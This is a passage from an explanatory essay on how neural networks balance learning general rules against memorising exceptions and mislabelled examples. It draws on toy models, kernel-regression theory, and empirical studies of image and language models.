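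*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit's team did not rigorously explain this order, and relates it to the finding that deep linear networks learn large singular values first. Exceptions are probably easier to learn than these experiments with random labels suggest, because penguins look much alike, whereas randomly labeled examples share nothing that predicts their labels.

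### Learned and then lost again

The equations above average over the whole data set. In practice, each training step uses a small batch, and most batches contain no penguins. Suppose s = 1 and q = −0.8, so the output for a penguin is +0.2. A step of size 0.1 on a single penguin lowers both weights by 0.12, to s = 0.88 and q = −0.92. The output is now −0.04, which is correct. But the next batches contain only other birds, which push s back to 1, and the penguin's output rises to +0.08, which is wrong again. This happens because half of each correction goes into the shared weight s, and training on other birds undoes that half.

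In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted such reversals in real networks. They defined a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect answer on a training example. Checking every image after every step would have taken too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a batch. Their counts are therefore minimums.

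Networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits learned 91.7% of the training images and never forgot them in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary more, the figure was 31.3%. The images that networks forgot most often tended to be atypical, and they were largely the same from run to run. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the networks forgot the wrongly labelled images most, and they either forgot each one at least once or never learned it.

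The team also tested whether a network needs to keep training on images to classify them correctly. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events (unforgettable) and 5,000 with at least one (forgettable), and trained a network on one group at a time, switching every 20 passes. The network lost little accuracy on the unforgettable images while training on the forgettable ones, but much more on the forgettable images while training on the unforgettable ones. This fits the two-weight model, in which training on sparrows also teaches the network about robins, but only training on penguins teaches it about penguins. The network can relearn images it has forgotten, though, and can still fit every label by the end of training.

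### Exceptions planted in an artificial language

These studies did not plant true exceptions and watch what happened to them, but Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) did in *Compositionality decomposed*. They used an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" turns the string around, so "reverse echo A B C" means to repeat the C and then reverse everything, which gives C C B A.

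The team chose four pairs of instructions and gave each pair a new meaning whenever the two occurred together. For example, the answer to "Reverse echo A B C" became A B C C. The pair itself clearly marked each exception, and each exception followed a consistent alternative rule. The networks never saw the regular answer for these pairs, so they could produce it only by extending what they had learned from the separate instructions.

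The researchers set the number of exceptions at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the occurrences of the rarer instruction in the pair. They trained an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time; a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring items together; and a transformer. Throughout training, they recorded how often each network gave the exceptional answer, the regular answer or something else.

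At a rate of 0.1%, all three networks applied the rule to most exceptions for part of training. At the peak, the transformer gave the regular answer for 88% of them, the convolutional network for 79% and the LSTM for 68%. The transformer and the convolutional network then gradually switched to the exceptional answers. The LSTM often stopped giving the regular answer but produced strings that matched neither answer, so a network can learn that the rule fails for an exception before it learns the correct answer.

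At a rate of 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the transformer and the LSTM still gave the regular answer for the exceptions when training had converged, and only the convolutional network had learned some of them. This is absorption in the strict sense, because the correct answers were in the training data and the networks still gave different ones.

The two-weight model predicts the direction of these results. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the wait for a correct answer ten times as long and makes p more likely to fall below k. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the networks would have stored the rarest exceptions with longer training, because overall performance can level off while a few examples are still improving. Hupkes and colleagues also warn that the differences between the three networks may not generalize, since they did not vary settings such as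 the number of layers.

### Sums with wrong answers

In some tasks, networks memorise first and find the rule later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of calculations. Accuracy on new cases jumped from chance to perfect, sometimes long after the networks had fitted the training data. The researchers called this delayed jump grokking. Networks' tendency to learn patterns first therefore depends on the task and the amount of data.

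Even an exception that a network has already memorised may be absorbed into the rule. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In their main example, they trained on half of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible pairs and gave 35% of those training pairs a random answer. They then varied the weight decay.

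| Weight decay setting | Accuracy on new sums | Answers to training sums with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | The wrong labels |
| 5 | Near 100% | Some wrong labels, otherwise the true sum |
| 15 | Near 100% | The true sum |
| 20 | Chance | Chance |

These settings are specific to one optimiser, so they cannot be compared with k in the two-weight model. At 15, the networks first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and the new sums. Their accuracy on the training labels later dropped from about 100% to about 65%, the share of labels that were correct, because they had unlearned the wrong ones. At 20, the networks also found the rule, but the penalty kept shrinking their weights until nothing useful remained.

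The network overrode more than a third of its training labels, about 1,650 of roughly 4,700, although Yang's Tolerance Principle would allow only about 556 exceptions. The wrong answers were random, so only one example supported each of them, whereas the correct answers all supported the same rule. In the two-weight model, a single example would mean a p of about 1/4,700. The outcome seems to depend on how many examples support each exception, not on the total number of exceptions.

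Doshi and colleagues could also see what weight decay had removed. Addition with remainders works like a clock face with 97 hours, and a network can solve it with waves. For each candidate answer c to the sum m + n, every hidden unit that has learned the rule contributes a term of the form

cos(2πf(m + n − c) / 97)

where f is the unit's own frequency. At the right answer, all the waves peak together; elsewhere they mostly cancel out. Units that serve the rule therefore have weights that repeat at regular intervals, which the team could measure.

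Without weight decay, the network contained one group of units with regular weights and another with irregular weights. When the researchers deleted the most irregular units first, the network lost the memorised wrong labels but still got new sums right. When they deleted the most regular units first, it lost the rule but kept the wrong labels. Strong weight decay replaced nearly all the irregular units with regular ones. So without weight decay, this small network had developed partly separate routes for the rule and the memorised answers. Kirov and Cotterell could not check whether their network had done the same.

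The labels that the network rejected in this experiment were wrong, so a developer would welcome the result. But the same weight decay would presumably also make the network reject a correct exception that appeared only once. How often this happens outside arithmetic is less clear. Regularisation did not stop the image networks of Zhang and colleagues from fitting most random labels, although those networks had no rule to learn instead. Dropout worked about as well as weight decay in the simplest network here, but only weight decay led a small transformer and a deeper network to reject all the wrong labels.

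### Errors that persist in a language model

Language models show a looser form of absorption when a frequent word pattern leads them to the wrong answer on sentences that need a less obvious one. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a model design from Meta, on 100 million words and tested versions saved throughout training. They used BLiMP, which has 67 classes of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should assign it a higher probability than the other.

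The team compared the model's average preference in the first 30% of the saved versions with that in the last 30%. The model favoured the grammatical sentences in both periods for 34 classes, changed from the wrong preference to the right one for nine, and changed from right to wrong for none. For the other 24 it had the wrong preference in both periods, although for one of these the preference was right by the final few versions.

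Manna and colleagues suggest that the model relies on pairs of neighbouring words early in training and has trouble recovering when those pairs are misleading. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is correct, but "Patrick is about to talk to" lacks an ending. The model can detect the error only by connecting "about" with the missing word at the end. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows a form of "to be" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that uses only neighbouring words will therefore assign the faulty sentence a higher probability.

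This explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers set aside ten of the 24 classes because the preference was weak or the sentences were badly matched, and judged by hand that word pairs could explain 12 of the remaining 14. They had not yet built a word-pair model to check these judgements. The study also does not show that the errors are permanent. The run ended after 30,800 steps, and on average the model did worse on the test than GPT-2, a 2019 model with much more training. In the two-weight model, an error that lasts until the end of a run may be permanent because weight decay outweighs the evidence, or it may disappear with more training. Testing the same model after a longer run, with and without weight decay, would help distinguish these explanations.

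### Rare cases that survive

Rarity alone does not doom an exception. In the two-weight model, penguins had only one feature of their own. Suppose instead that they have m distinctive features, such as flippers and an upright stance, each with its own weight. The model can then spread the correction over m small weights, which costs less under weight decay than one large weight. The same calculation as before gives

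output for a penguin ≈ (k − mp) / (k + mp)

so the rule absorbs the exception only if m × p is below k. With p = 0.001 and k = 0.01, a single feature left the output at +0.8. Twenty features bring it down to about −0.3, which is correct. Without weight decay, they also shorten the wait for a correct answer from about 690 to about 35. The formula assumes that no other bird has these features. If puffins share some of them, spillover is likely.

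Saxe and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the size of a group and its distinctiveness. They hid a group of items with shared features in a large, noisy data set, and calculated when a deep linear network would discover it. The network learns nothing about the group unless this quantity exceeds 1:

coherence = S × (items in the group × features they share) / √(all items × all features)

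S measures how much more often the features occur inside the group than outside it. With 1,000 items and 1,600 features in total, and S = 1, the number of items in the group multiplied by the number of features they share must exceed about 1,265. A group of 40 items that share 40 features meets this condition, but a group of ten would need at least 127 shared features.

The answers must also be consistent. If a quarter of the penguins carried the wrong label "flies", the best output for a penguin would be the average of the labels, −0.5. With one distinctive feature and weight decay, p would then have to be above 2k, twice as high as before, for penguins to get a negative output. The exceptions that Hupkes's team planted had both a clear marker and a consistent answer, which may be why the networks learned them with almost no overgeneralisation at a rate of 0.5%. At 0.01%, these advantages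 were not enough for two of the three networks.

Finally, the network needs spare capacity and time to use it. Arpit and colleagues found that when some of the MNIST training images were noise, larger networks did better on new digits than smaller ones. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the odd examples without disturbing what it has learned about the rest. They found no such benefit for random labels on CIFAR-10.

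## How one network can hold a rule and its exceptions

The two-weight model could store penguins because it had a weight that no other bird used. Nobody sets aside such a weight in a real network, where most weights affect the answers for many birds. Two theoretical studies from 2026 work out how a network can keep both a rule and its exceptions, and when it fails to. Both use kernel regression, a method simple enough that its results can be calculated exactly.

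### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to each training example. For a photograph x and N training photographs,

output for x = w₁ × K(x, x₁) + w₂ × K(x, x₂) + … + w_N × K(x, x_N)

The kernel K is a fixed formula for the similarity of two examples. Training sets the weights w, one for each training example. As before, the sign of the output gives the answer.

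Training balances the squared errors against a penalty of strength λ, which does the job of weight decay. At the best compromise, every training example satisfies

label − output = λ × the example's own weight

When λ is close to zero, the outputs match the labels if the kernel is flexible enough. When λ is larger, the outputs are furthest from the labels on the examples with large weights. These examples tend to include the exceptions, because the other examples pull the output towards the rule's answer and it takes a large weight to offset them.

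Kernel regression is also a rough model of a neural network. Training only the last layer of a very wide network, with the first layer left at its random starting weights, gives kernel regression. The kernel depends on the activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike ordinary networks, this kind of network cannot learn new features of its inputs, so its behaviour needs checking against theirs.

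### Random facts mixed into a rule

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses kernel regression to study a mixture of regular and arbitrary labels. Each example is a list of d random numbers. The rule is a hidden formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, giving the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A fraction ε of the training examples, called facts, get their labels from a coin toss instead. The learner gets no information about which examples are facts. About half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so if 10% of the training examples are facts, about 5% of all training examples contradict the rule.

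The model has two errors:

rule error = share of new examples on which the answer differs from the rule's

fact error = share of the facts in the training set on which the answer differs from the assigned label

A learner that learned the rule perfectly and stored nothing else would have zero rule error and 50% fact error. During training, the facts are no different from label noise. The only difference is in how the learner is scored, because a researcher who regarded the facts as noise would ignore the fact error.

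When d is large, both errors depend on just two numbers taken from the kernel. Let ρ be the overlap between two examples, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Two random examples of 3,000 numbers each typically have an overlap of about 0.02, positive or negative. The kernel turns the overlap into a similarity K(ρ), and the two coefficients are

R = K′(0), which serves the rule

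F = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), which stores facts

Farné and colleagues write R and F as μ₁² and μ⋆². R is the rate at which similarity rises with overlap when the overlap is small. One small overlap carries very little information about the hidden formula, but thousands of them together give an estimate of it. F is how much more similar an example is to itself than a straight line with slope R would predict. No other example in this random data is close enough to share that extra similarity, so through F, a training example's weight can correct that example's output without changing the output for anything else.

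So the output for a new example consists of a rule part only, while the output for a training example is the rule part plus F times its own weight. Combining this with the earlier equation, in which the remaining error is λ times the same weight, gives

output for a training example = m × label + (1 − m) × rule part, where m = F / (F + λ)

With no penalty, m is 1 and the model returns every label exactly. As λ grows, m shrinks and the answer depends more on the rule part, even for training examples.

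### What the best penalty costs

A developer would usually choose λ to get the lowest error on new cases. For squared errors, Farné and colleagues found the best value exactly:

best λ = R × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − F, or zero if this is negative

The ReLU kernel has K(0) ≈ 0.159, K′(0) = 0.25 and K(1) = 0.5, so R = 0.25 and F ≈ 0.091. With 10% facts, the bracket is about 0.939, and

best λ ≈ 0.25 × 0.939 − 0.091 ≈ 0.14

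This penalty is above zero, so learning the rule as well as possible means losing some facts. At this penalty, m is about 0.39. For a fact with label +1, if the rule part is −0.5, the output is 0.39 − 0.61 × 0.5, or about +0.08, and the model keeps the fact. If the rule part is −0.8, the output is about −0.10 and the model loses it. The model loses the facts that the rule contradicts most strongly.

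The table shows the equations' results for three kernels when 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 training examples for every number in an input. The linear kernel corresponds to a network with a single layer of weights, and erf is a smooth, S-shaped activation function. For the kernel in the last row, F is 0.939 times R.

| Kernel | Rule error, best λ | Fact error, best λ | Rule error, λ near zero | Fact error, λ near zero |
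|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| erf | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | 20.8% | 1.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| F = 0.939 × R | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The rule errors are high because there is so little data. Even the best possible method would have an error of 20.1%.

The linear model has to trade learning the rule against memorizing the exceptions. Its similarity measure rises in a straight line from unrelated inputs to identical ones, so F is zero and its outputs follow the same formula for training examples and new ones. It can fit a fact that contradicts the rule only by changing its estimate of the rule, which changes its answers everywhere. Removing the penalty recovers a few of these facts but increases the rule error.

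The other kernels can store facts, but F also affects the rule. The rule part is the same as in a linear model with a penalty of (λ + F) / R. F therefore acts on the rule like extra regularisation, and performance on new cases depends on the total, λ + F. In the last row of the table, F alone provides the right total, so the model needs no penalty. It can keep every fact and still learn the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With a larger F, the model would still keep every fact, but it would smooth the rule too much, and no positive λ could correct that.

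The right balance between F and R depends on both the data and the loss. With 20% facts instead of 10%, F would have to be about 1.45 times R. With the hinge loss, which stops penalizing an output once it is far enough on the correct side of zero, Farné and colleagues found no kernel that reached the lowest possible rule error without losing some facts.

### Benign overfitting

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits every training label, including wrong ones, and still does well on new cases. In the ReLU row, for example, the model has almost no penalty and stores every random label, yet its rule error rises only from 20.8% to 21.2%. Farné and colleagues point out that benign overfitting does not mean the best possible accuracy on new cases. Here, a larger penalty would improve that accuracy slightly, but the model would also lose 1.3% of the facts. That loss matters if the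 facts are real exceptions, such as penguins, but not if they are errors, such as mislabelled sparrows.

A less visible drawback is that these kernels learn the rule slowly as the data grows. With squared errors and a fixed share of facts, the rule error of every such kernel eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The best possible method for learning the rule alone would need only twice as much. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could learn the rule at the faster rate and also keep the facts.

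### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10 to test whether these results carry over to real images. They labeled cats +1, dogs −1, and cars at random. With fixed kernels, the trade-off between the two errors appeared again. However, two kernels with the same R and F no longer gave the same results, so these two coefficients do not fully determine the results on real images.

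The team then tested networks that learn their own features. The training set had 6,144 images, including 1,228 randomly labelled cars, and the test set had 2,000 new cats and dogs. They trained a wide two-layer network and a four-layer network without weight decay. Each had about 2.7 million weights. Then they froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with penalties from zero to extremely large. They repeated this from five random starts. For comparison, they did the same with a two-layer network whose features were still random.

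With random features, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on cats and dogs made the network forget a substantial share of the cars. Learned features improved both results in the two-layer network but did not remove the trade-off. The four-layer network gave the assigned label for every car at the penalty where its accuracy on new cats and dogs was highest.

Farné and colleagues say that the experiment does not explain how training produces such features or show that the extra depth caused the improvement. They also trained whole networks with different amounts of weight decay and saw the same tendency, but several of those runs ended before training had levelled off, so they treat the results as a rough check.

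Two features of the design probably made the facts easier to keep. The penalty applied only to the last layer, after the earlier layers had been trained on the random labels without it. The facts were also all about cars, while the rule was about cats and dogs. A network can separate cars from animals and then store the cars' labels without much risk to the rule. A penguin is a harder exception to store because it shares many features with the birds that follow the rule.

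### A ranking with one exception

The Rules-and-Facts model also can't be used to test local spillover, because its inputs are random and no two are similar. It has no equivalent of the puffin, which a network might confuse with a penguin. Cheng and Lippl's ranking task allows such a test because its examples share parts.

Their main case has nine items, which can be thought of as teams numbered from strongest to weakest. The training data contains the results for neighbouring teams and one exception, in which team 6 beats team 4, so teams 4, 5 and 6 form a loop like rock, paper, scissors. The learner should remember every result in the training data and also infer that team 1 beats team 3, and that team 3 beats team 7 on the other side of the loop. The second inference is less certain, since a ranking with one exception might have others. Cheng and Lippl checked it against poker, where the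 odds of one starting hand beating another contain such loops, and found that the ranking usually held across them.

The model is again kernel regression. It behaves as if it had one set of units that gives each team a rank and another that can store a correction for one pair, such as "team 6 against team 4", without affecting any other pair. The balance between the two sets is a number from 0 to 1, called *a*. At *a* = 0 the model has only ranks, so it cannot store the loop. At *a* = 1 it has only a table of pairs, so it stores every result but cannot predict results for new pairs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, *a* is about 0.15.

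For a pair in the training data, the model's output is

output = m × label + (1 − m) × rank difference, where m = a / (a + 1/c)

For any other pair, the output is the rank difference alone. The number c is large when regularisation is weak, so 1/c corresponds to λ. The formula is the same as in the Rules-and-Facts model, with a in place of F.

Take the pair "team 4 against team 5", which has the label +1 because team 4 won. Suppose the model ranks team 4 below team 5, with a rank difference of −0.3. With a = 0.15 and weak regularisation, c = 100, the result is

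m = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94, output ≈ 0.94 − 0.06 × 0.3 ≈ +0.92

The model gets the pair right. With stronger regularisation, c = 1,

m = 0.15 / (0.15 + 1) ≈ 0.13, output ≈ 0.13 − 0.87 × 0.3 ≈ −0.13

and the model now predicts that team 5 wins. Holding the rank difference at −0.3 keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the full solution it changes with c. It is about −0.20 at c = 100 and −0.15 at c = 1, which gives outputs of about +0.93 and almost exactly zero. At c = 1, the model is therefore at the point of losing this result.

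Win-loss records explain why team 4 would rank below team 5. Team 4 beats team 5 but loses to teams 3 and 6. Team 5 has one win and one loss. Team 6 beats teams 4 and 7 and loses only to team 5. A learner that must give each team a single score will tend to rank team 6 above team 5 and team 5 above team 4, the reverse of the true order.

The reversed ranks agree with the exception, so the model keeps predicting that team 6 beats team 4 even under strong regularisation. It instead gets the ordinary results next to the exception wrong, "4 beats 5" and "5 beats 6", so a developer who tested only the exception would miss these errors.

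### How the damage spreads

The distortion also reaches teams outside the loop. Cheng and Lippl trace this to the penalty on weights, which is proportional to

2/(1 − a) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/a × (sum of squared pair corrections)

The penalty on ranks is smallest when they are close to zero. Ranks must fall from team 1 to team 3 and from team 7 to team 9, but the model can lower the penalty by shifting the first group down and the second group up until each is centred near zero. The ranks in the loop between them then have to rise, which increases the penalty on the pair corrections because they must override the ranks for "4 beats 5" and "5 beats 6". That penalty is smallest when the three teams in the loop have equal ranks. Training reaches a compromise between the two penalties, in which the ranks rise somewhat through the loop and the ranks of the groups on either side move towards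 each other.

The model is most likely to be wrong about team 3 against team 7, which spans the loop. With a = 0.15, its output for this pair is +0.27 at c = 100. At c = 1, where regularisation is stronger, the output falls to −0.04, and the model wrongly predicts that team 7 wins. No training example directly supports that prediction. As long as a is below 1, the model stays correct on pairs on the same side of the loop, such as team 1 against team 3, however strong the regularisation. Without the exception, it would get every new pair right.

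A larger *a* makes the loop easier to store but distorts the ranks more. Adding ordinary teams above and below the loop makes inference across it much harder, while lengthening the loop has a weaker effect.

In both theories, regularisation puts stored results at risk, but its effect on the rule differs. In the Rules-and-Facts model, with most kernels that have a small F, some regularisation improves the answers for new cases. In the ranking task, it makes them worse. This is probably because the models are tested differently. Farné and colleagues test on new examples of the same kind as those in training, where smoothing out random labels helps. Cheng and Lippl train on neighbouring teams and test on teams further apart, so small errors in the ranks matter more. They describe the memorisation in their model as benign only for small values of a and without explicit regularisation.

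### Fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl tested their predictions on four language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion. They fine-tuned each model either on questions such as whether one baseball team would beat another, using real or invented team names, or on comparisons of poker hands. They made 100 random sets of results for each version with team names and 50 for each version with poker hands.

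They fine-tuned the models in three ways. Full fine-tuning, which they used only for the two smaller models, could change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) added small sets of new weights and trained only those. The third method trained only the final layer, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their starting values.

When the results followed a perfect ranking, the models mostly inferred new results correctly. With the exception added, they still did better than chance on pairs from the same side of the loop. They were much less reliable on pairs within the loop or across it, and some models did worse than chance on these.

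When only the final layer was trained, the results matched the theory closely. As the penalty grew, accuracy on "4 beats 5" and "5 beats 6" fell much faster than on "6 beats 4", and only the first two dropped below chance. Accuracy on team 3 against team 7 also fell below chance, while accuracy on team 1 against team 3 did not. Cheng and Lippl acknowledge that this is a fairly easy test for the theory, because training only the last layer is mathematically close to kernel regression. Full fine-tuning is a harder test, and there too, adding ordinary teams hurt more than lengthening the loop.

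LoRA fitted the theory less well. Its rank, which sets how many new weights it adds, should limit learning in roughly the way regularisation does. But a lower rank often improved performance within the loop, and the theory does not explain why. The theory also leaves out prior knowledge, yet with a perfect ranking, most models learned real poker rankings better than reversed ones.

### Where trained networks keep exceptions

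In both theories, the model uses shared weights to produce an output and adds a correction for a particular example. Neither theory identifies where an ordinary trained network would hold such corrections. The addition network that Doshi and colleagues studied kept its wrong answers in partly separate units, but it was small and its rule was unusually regular.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the conclusion of several earlier studies that the early layers of image networks learn general features and the last few layers memorise. They used three collections of images and changed 10% of the labels at random. In one experiment, they reset one layer of a fully trained network to its random starting weights and retrained that layer alone, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still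 gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels almost every time. The retraining had not used those labels, so the information had to be in the other layers.

They then switched off the individual units that mattered most for a given image until the network's answer changed. In the layers that scan an image for local patterns, a "unit" was a whole channel, meaning one pattern detector applied across the image. On CIFAR-10, they had to switch off an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the units behind a mislabelled image also did less damage to the network's other answers. For both kinds of image, the units were scattered across much the same layers. A wrong label therefore seems to depend on a few units in different parts of the network.

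Maini and colleagues also found a way to control where memorisation happens. They kept some units active for every image and assigned each image a small extra set that was active only when that image came up in training. After training, they switched off all the extra units.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Extra units on | Extra units off |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images (assigned label) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
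| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network forgot nearly all the wrong labels and did better on new images. But it also forgot about 9% of the labels that the researchers had left unchanged. They inspected these images and found that most were ambiguous, wrongly labelled in the original collection, or so unusual that a network would have to memorise them. The method therefore removes some valid exceptions along with the errors.

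The same study raises a doubt about benign overfitting. During training, the mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data but pushed on the weights about as hard as all the others together, and mostly in the opposite direction. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that memorising wrong labels interferes with learning the rest. The opposition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pushes from the two groups must nearly cancel whenever training is close to a balance. Accuracy on new images rose when the extra units were off, which is better evidence that the wrong labels did some harm.

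### Different layers for different tasks

Researchers had disagreed about whether language models store facts in their lower, middle or final layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tried to clarify this by using mislabelled examples, as the image studies had. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on 12 tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, with 15% of the labels changed.

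They compared four ways of finding where a model memorises, first checking them on models in which only two known layers could learn the mislabelled task. Two methods were almost always right. One replaced layers with those of a twin model trained on the correct labels, and the other retrained layers on correctly labelled examples, much as Maini's team had done. The other two, which used gradients and the model's internal activity, picked a correct layer only a little over 60% of the time. Unreliable methods may therefore explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

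Changing any single layer usually made the model forget less than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing the memorisation completely required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Each layer moved a mislabelled example a little further towards its assigned class. The early layers mattered most for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while the very first layers and some in the middle mattered most for film reviews. Later layers mattered more in tasks where the model did better on new data.

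### Sharp and flat directions

A third approach is to study combinations of weights instead of layers or units. A direction of change in the weights has high curvature if the loss rises steeply on both sides, and is flat if the loss hardly changes. In the two-weight model without weight decay, the curvature is 1 for the weight that every bird uses and 0.001 for the weight that only penguins use, because one bird in 1,000 is a penguin. Changing the penguin weight affects penguins a lot but barely changes the average loss.

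*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applies this idea to language models and image networks. Its experiments suggest that high-curvature directions mostly support structure shared by many examples, while flatter directions mostly support reciting training text. Removing the flatter directions strongly reduced recitation but left the language models coherent, and in image networks it improved accuracy on new images.

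The edit also disproportionately damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts without a source text. Answering questions from a supplied text and logical reasoning without numbers mostly survived, and sometimes improved. Losing facts makes sense, since many facts are useful in only a few contexts and should contribute little to the average curvature. The loss of arithmetic is harder to explain, because arithmetic follows rules. Flat directions therefore hold more than exceptions, possibly including rules that only a small share of the training text uses.

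None of these studies found a single layer that stores the exceptions. A handful of units for each example, scattered through the network, could explain both the few units found in the image networks and the many layers found in the language models. This remains a guess, because Dankers and Titov did not count units in the experiments described here. The curvature results are compatible with storage in a few units or across many layers, since one direction can involve small changes to many weights.

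The studies also examined different kinds of memorised material, random wrong labels and recited text, and neither is much like a group of real exceptions such as penguins. Maini and colleagues came closest to testing real exceptions when they repeated the layer experiments on atypical but correctly labelled images that networks have to memorise. These images were at least as hard to trace to a layer as the mislabelled ones. The network still classified all of them correctly after any one layer was reset and retrained without them.

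## Why accurate learning can require memorising rare examples

Memorising a rare example can help a network with new cases, because rare examples in real data usually resemble others. A network that has stored one photograph of a kakapo may get the next kakapo right too. Memorising had no such benefit in Farné and colleagues' model, where a stored fact had no bearing on any other example. Feldman formalised the benefit of memorising in a theorem about how much accuracy a learner loses by not fitting rare examples.

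### One photograph of each species

Suppose a learner must tell from a photograph whether a bird migrates, and a species' appearance gives no clue. The learner can only guess until it has seen that species with its label. It trains on 1,000 labelled photographs. Half of all photographs, in training and afterwards, show one of 500 ordinary species, each of which accounts for one photograph in 1,000. The other half show one of 500,000 kinds of oddity, such as hybrids and escaped pets, each of which accounts for one photograph in a million. Feldman uses a mixture with these proportions to compare the new theory with older ones.

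By chance, about 184 of the ordinary species will appear exactly once in the training data, 132 more than once and 184 not at all. Nearly all of the 500 or so oddities will also appear once, which makes about 684 singletons. The 184 from ordinary species are useful, because each helps with one in every 1,000 new photographs. The other 500 are almost useless, because the same oddity will hardly ever come up again. But the learner cannot tell from a single photograph how common its kind is.

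A learner that fits every label still has to guess about kinds it has never seen, and it gets about 34% of new photographs wrong. If it ignores the singletons and guesses about their kinds too, its error rises to about 43%. A learner with a list of the true frequencies could ignore the oddities and lose almost no accuracy. Without that list, it has to fit the 500 worthless photographs to be sure of fitting the 184 useful ones.

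Older theories of generalisation don't account for the benefit of memorising rare examples. Their guarantees must hold however common or rare each kind of example is, including when singletons, the examples that are the only one of their kind in the training data, are of no use for predicting new cases. Feldman points out that a developer who used such a guarantee to decide how much to memorise would choose not to fit any singletons.

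### What each unfitted singleton costs

The theorem compares a learner with the best possible learner that has the same training data and the same prior information. In its simplest form,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

The quantity τ₁ (tau-one) is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among n training examples. If α is the frequency of a kind, then

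τ₁ = average of α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ / average of α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

with both averages taken over all kinds. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is n × α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula is an average of the frequencies in which kinds that are likely to appear once count for more. In the migration example, 184 of the 684 singletons have a frequency of 1/1,000 and the rest have almost none, so τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000.

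The proof relies on the frequencies being independent of the labels. The labels therefore add no information about how common a singleton's kind is, and the best estimate of its frequency is τ₁ for every singleton. A learner that gets the singleton wrong will get that share of new cases wrong. By the same reasoning, mistakes on kinds that appear twice, three times and so on affect a larger share of new cases.

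Feldman also calculates the added error for a more realistic list of frequencies, Zipf's, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 examples, each singleton the learner fails to fit adds at least about 0.47/n to its error, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest kind, 0.09/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes is right a tenth of the time, so guessing lowers this to about 7 points. Ignoring singletons would therefore raise the error from about 15%, the best possible here, to about 22%. With two classes, it would add about 4 points to a best possible error of 8.5%.

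The argument depends on kinds with frequencies around 1/n making up a sizeable share of the data. If every kind were instead either common enough to appear many times or as rare as the oddities, the training data could still contain plenty of singletons, but τ₁ would be close to zero and a learner could safely ignore them all. As evidence that kinds of intermediate frequency often do make up a sizeable share, Feldman cites counts from a large collection of photographs. A few object classes were common and a great many were rare, and the same was true of the ways in which buses and people were partly hidden from view.

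### What the theorem assumes

The argument depends most on the assumption that fitting one example helps with others of its kind, which Feldman calls coupling. Without coupling, fitting would not help with new examples, because a developer could alter a model to give wrong answers on exactly its training photographs without affecting its answers on any others. The strength of coupling ranges from 0 to 1 and multiplies the loss from each unfitted singleton. At a strength of 0.5, the 7-point loss in the Zipf example would shrink to about 3.5 points.

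Coupling is easy to justify for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example, if members of each group look more like one another than like anything else. Feldman also proves that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have very many dimensions and the groups are sufficiently distinct. The argument for deep networks is only an analogy, based on findings that their last layers behave somewhat like both methods.

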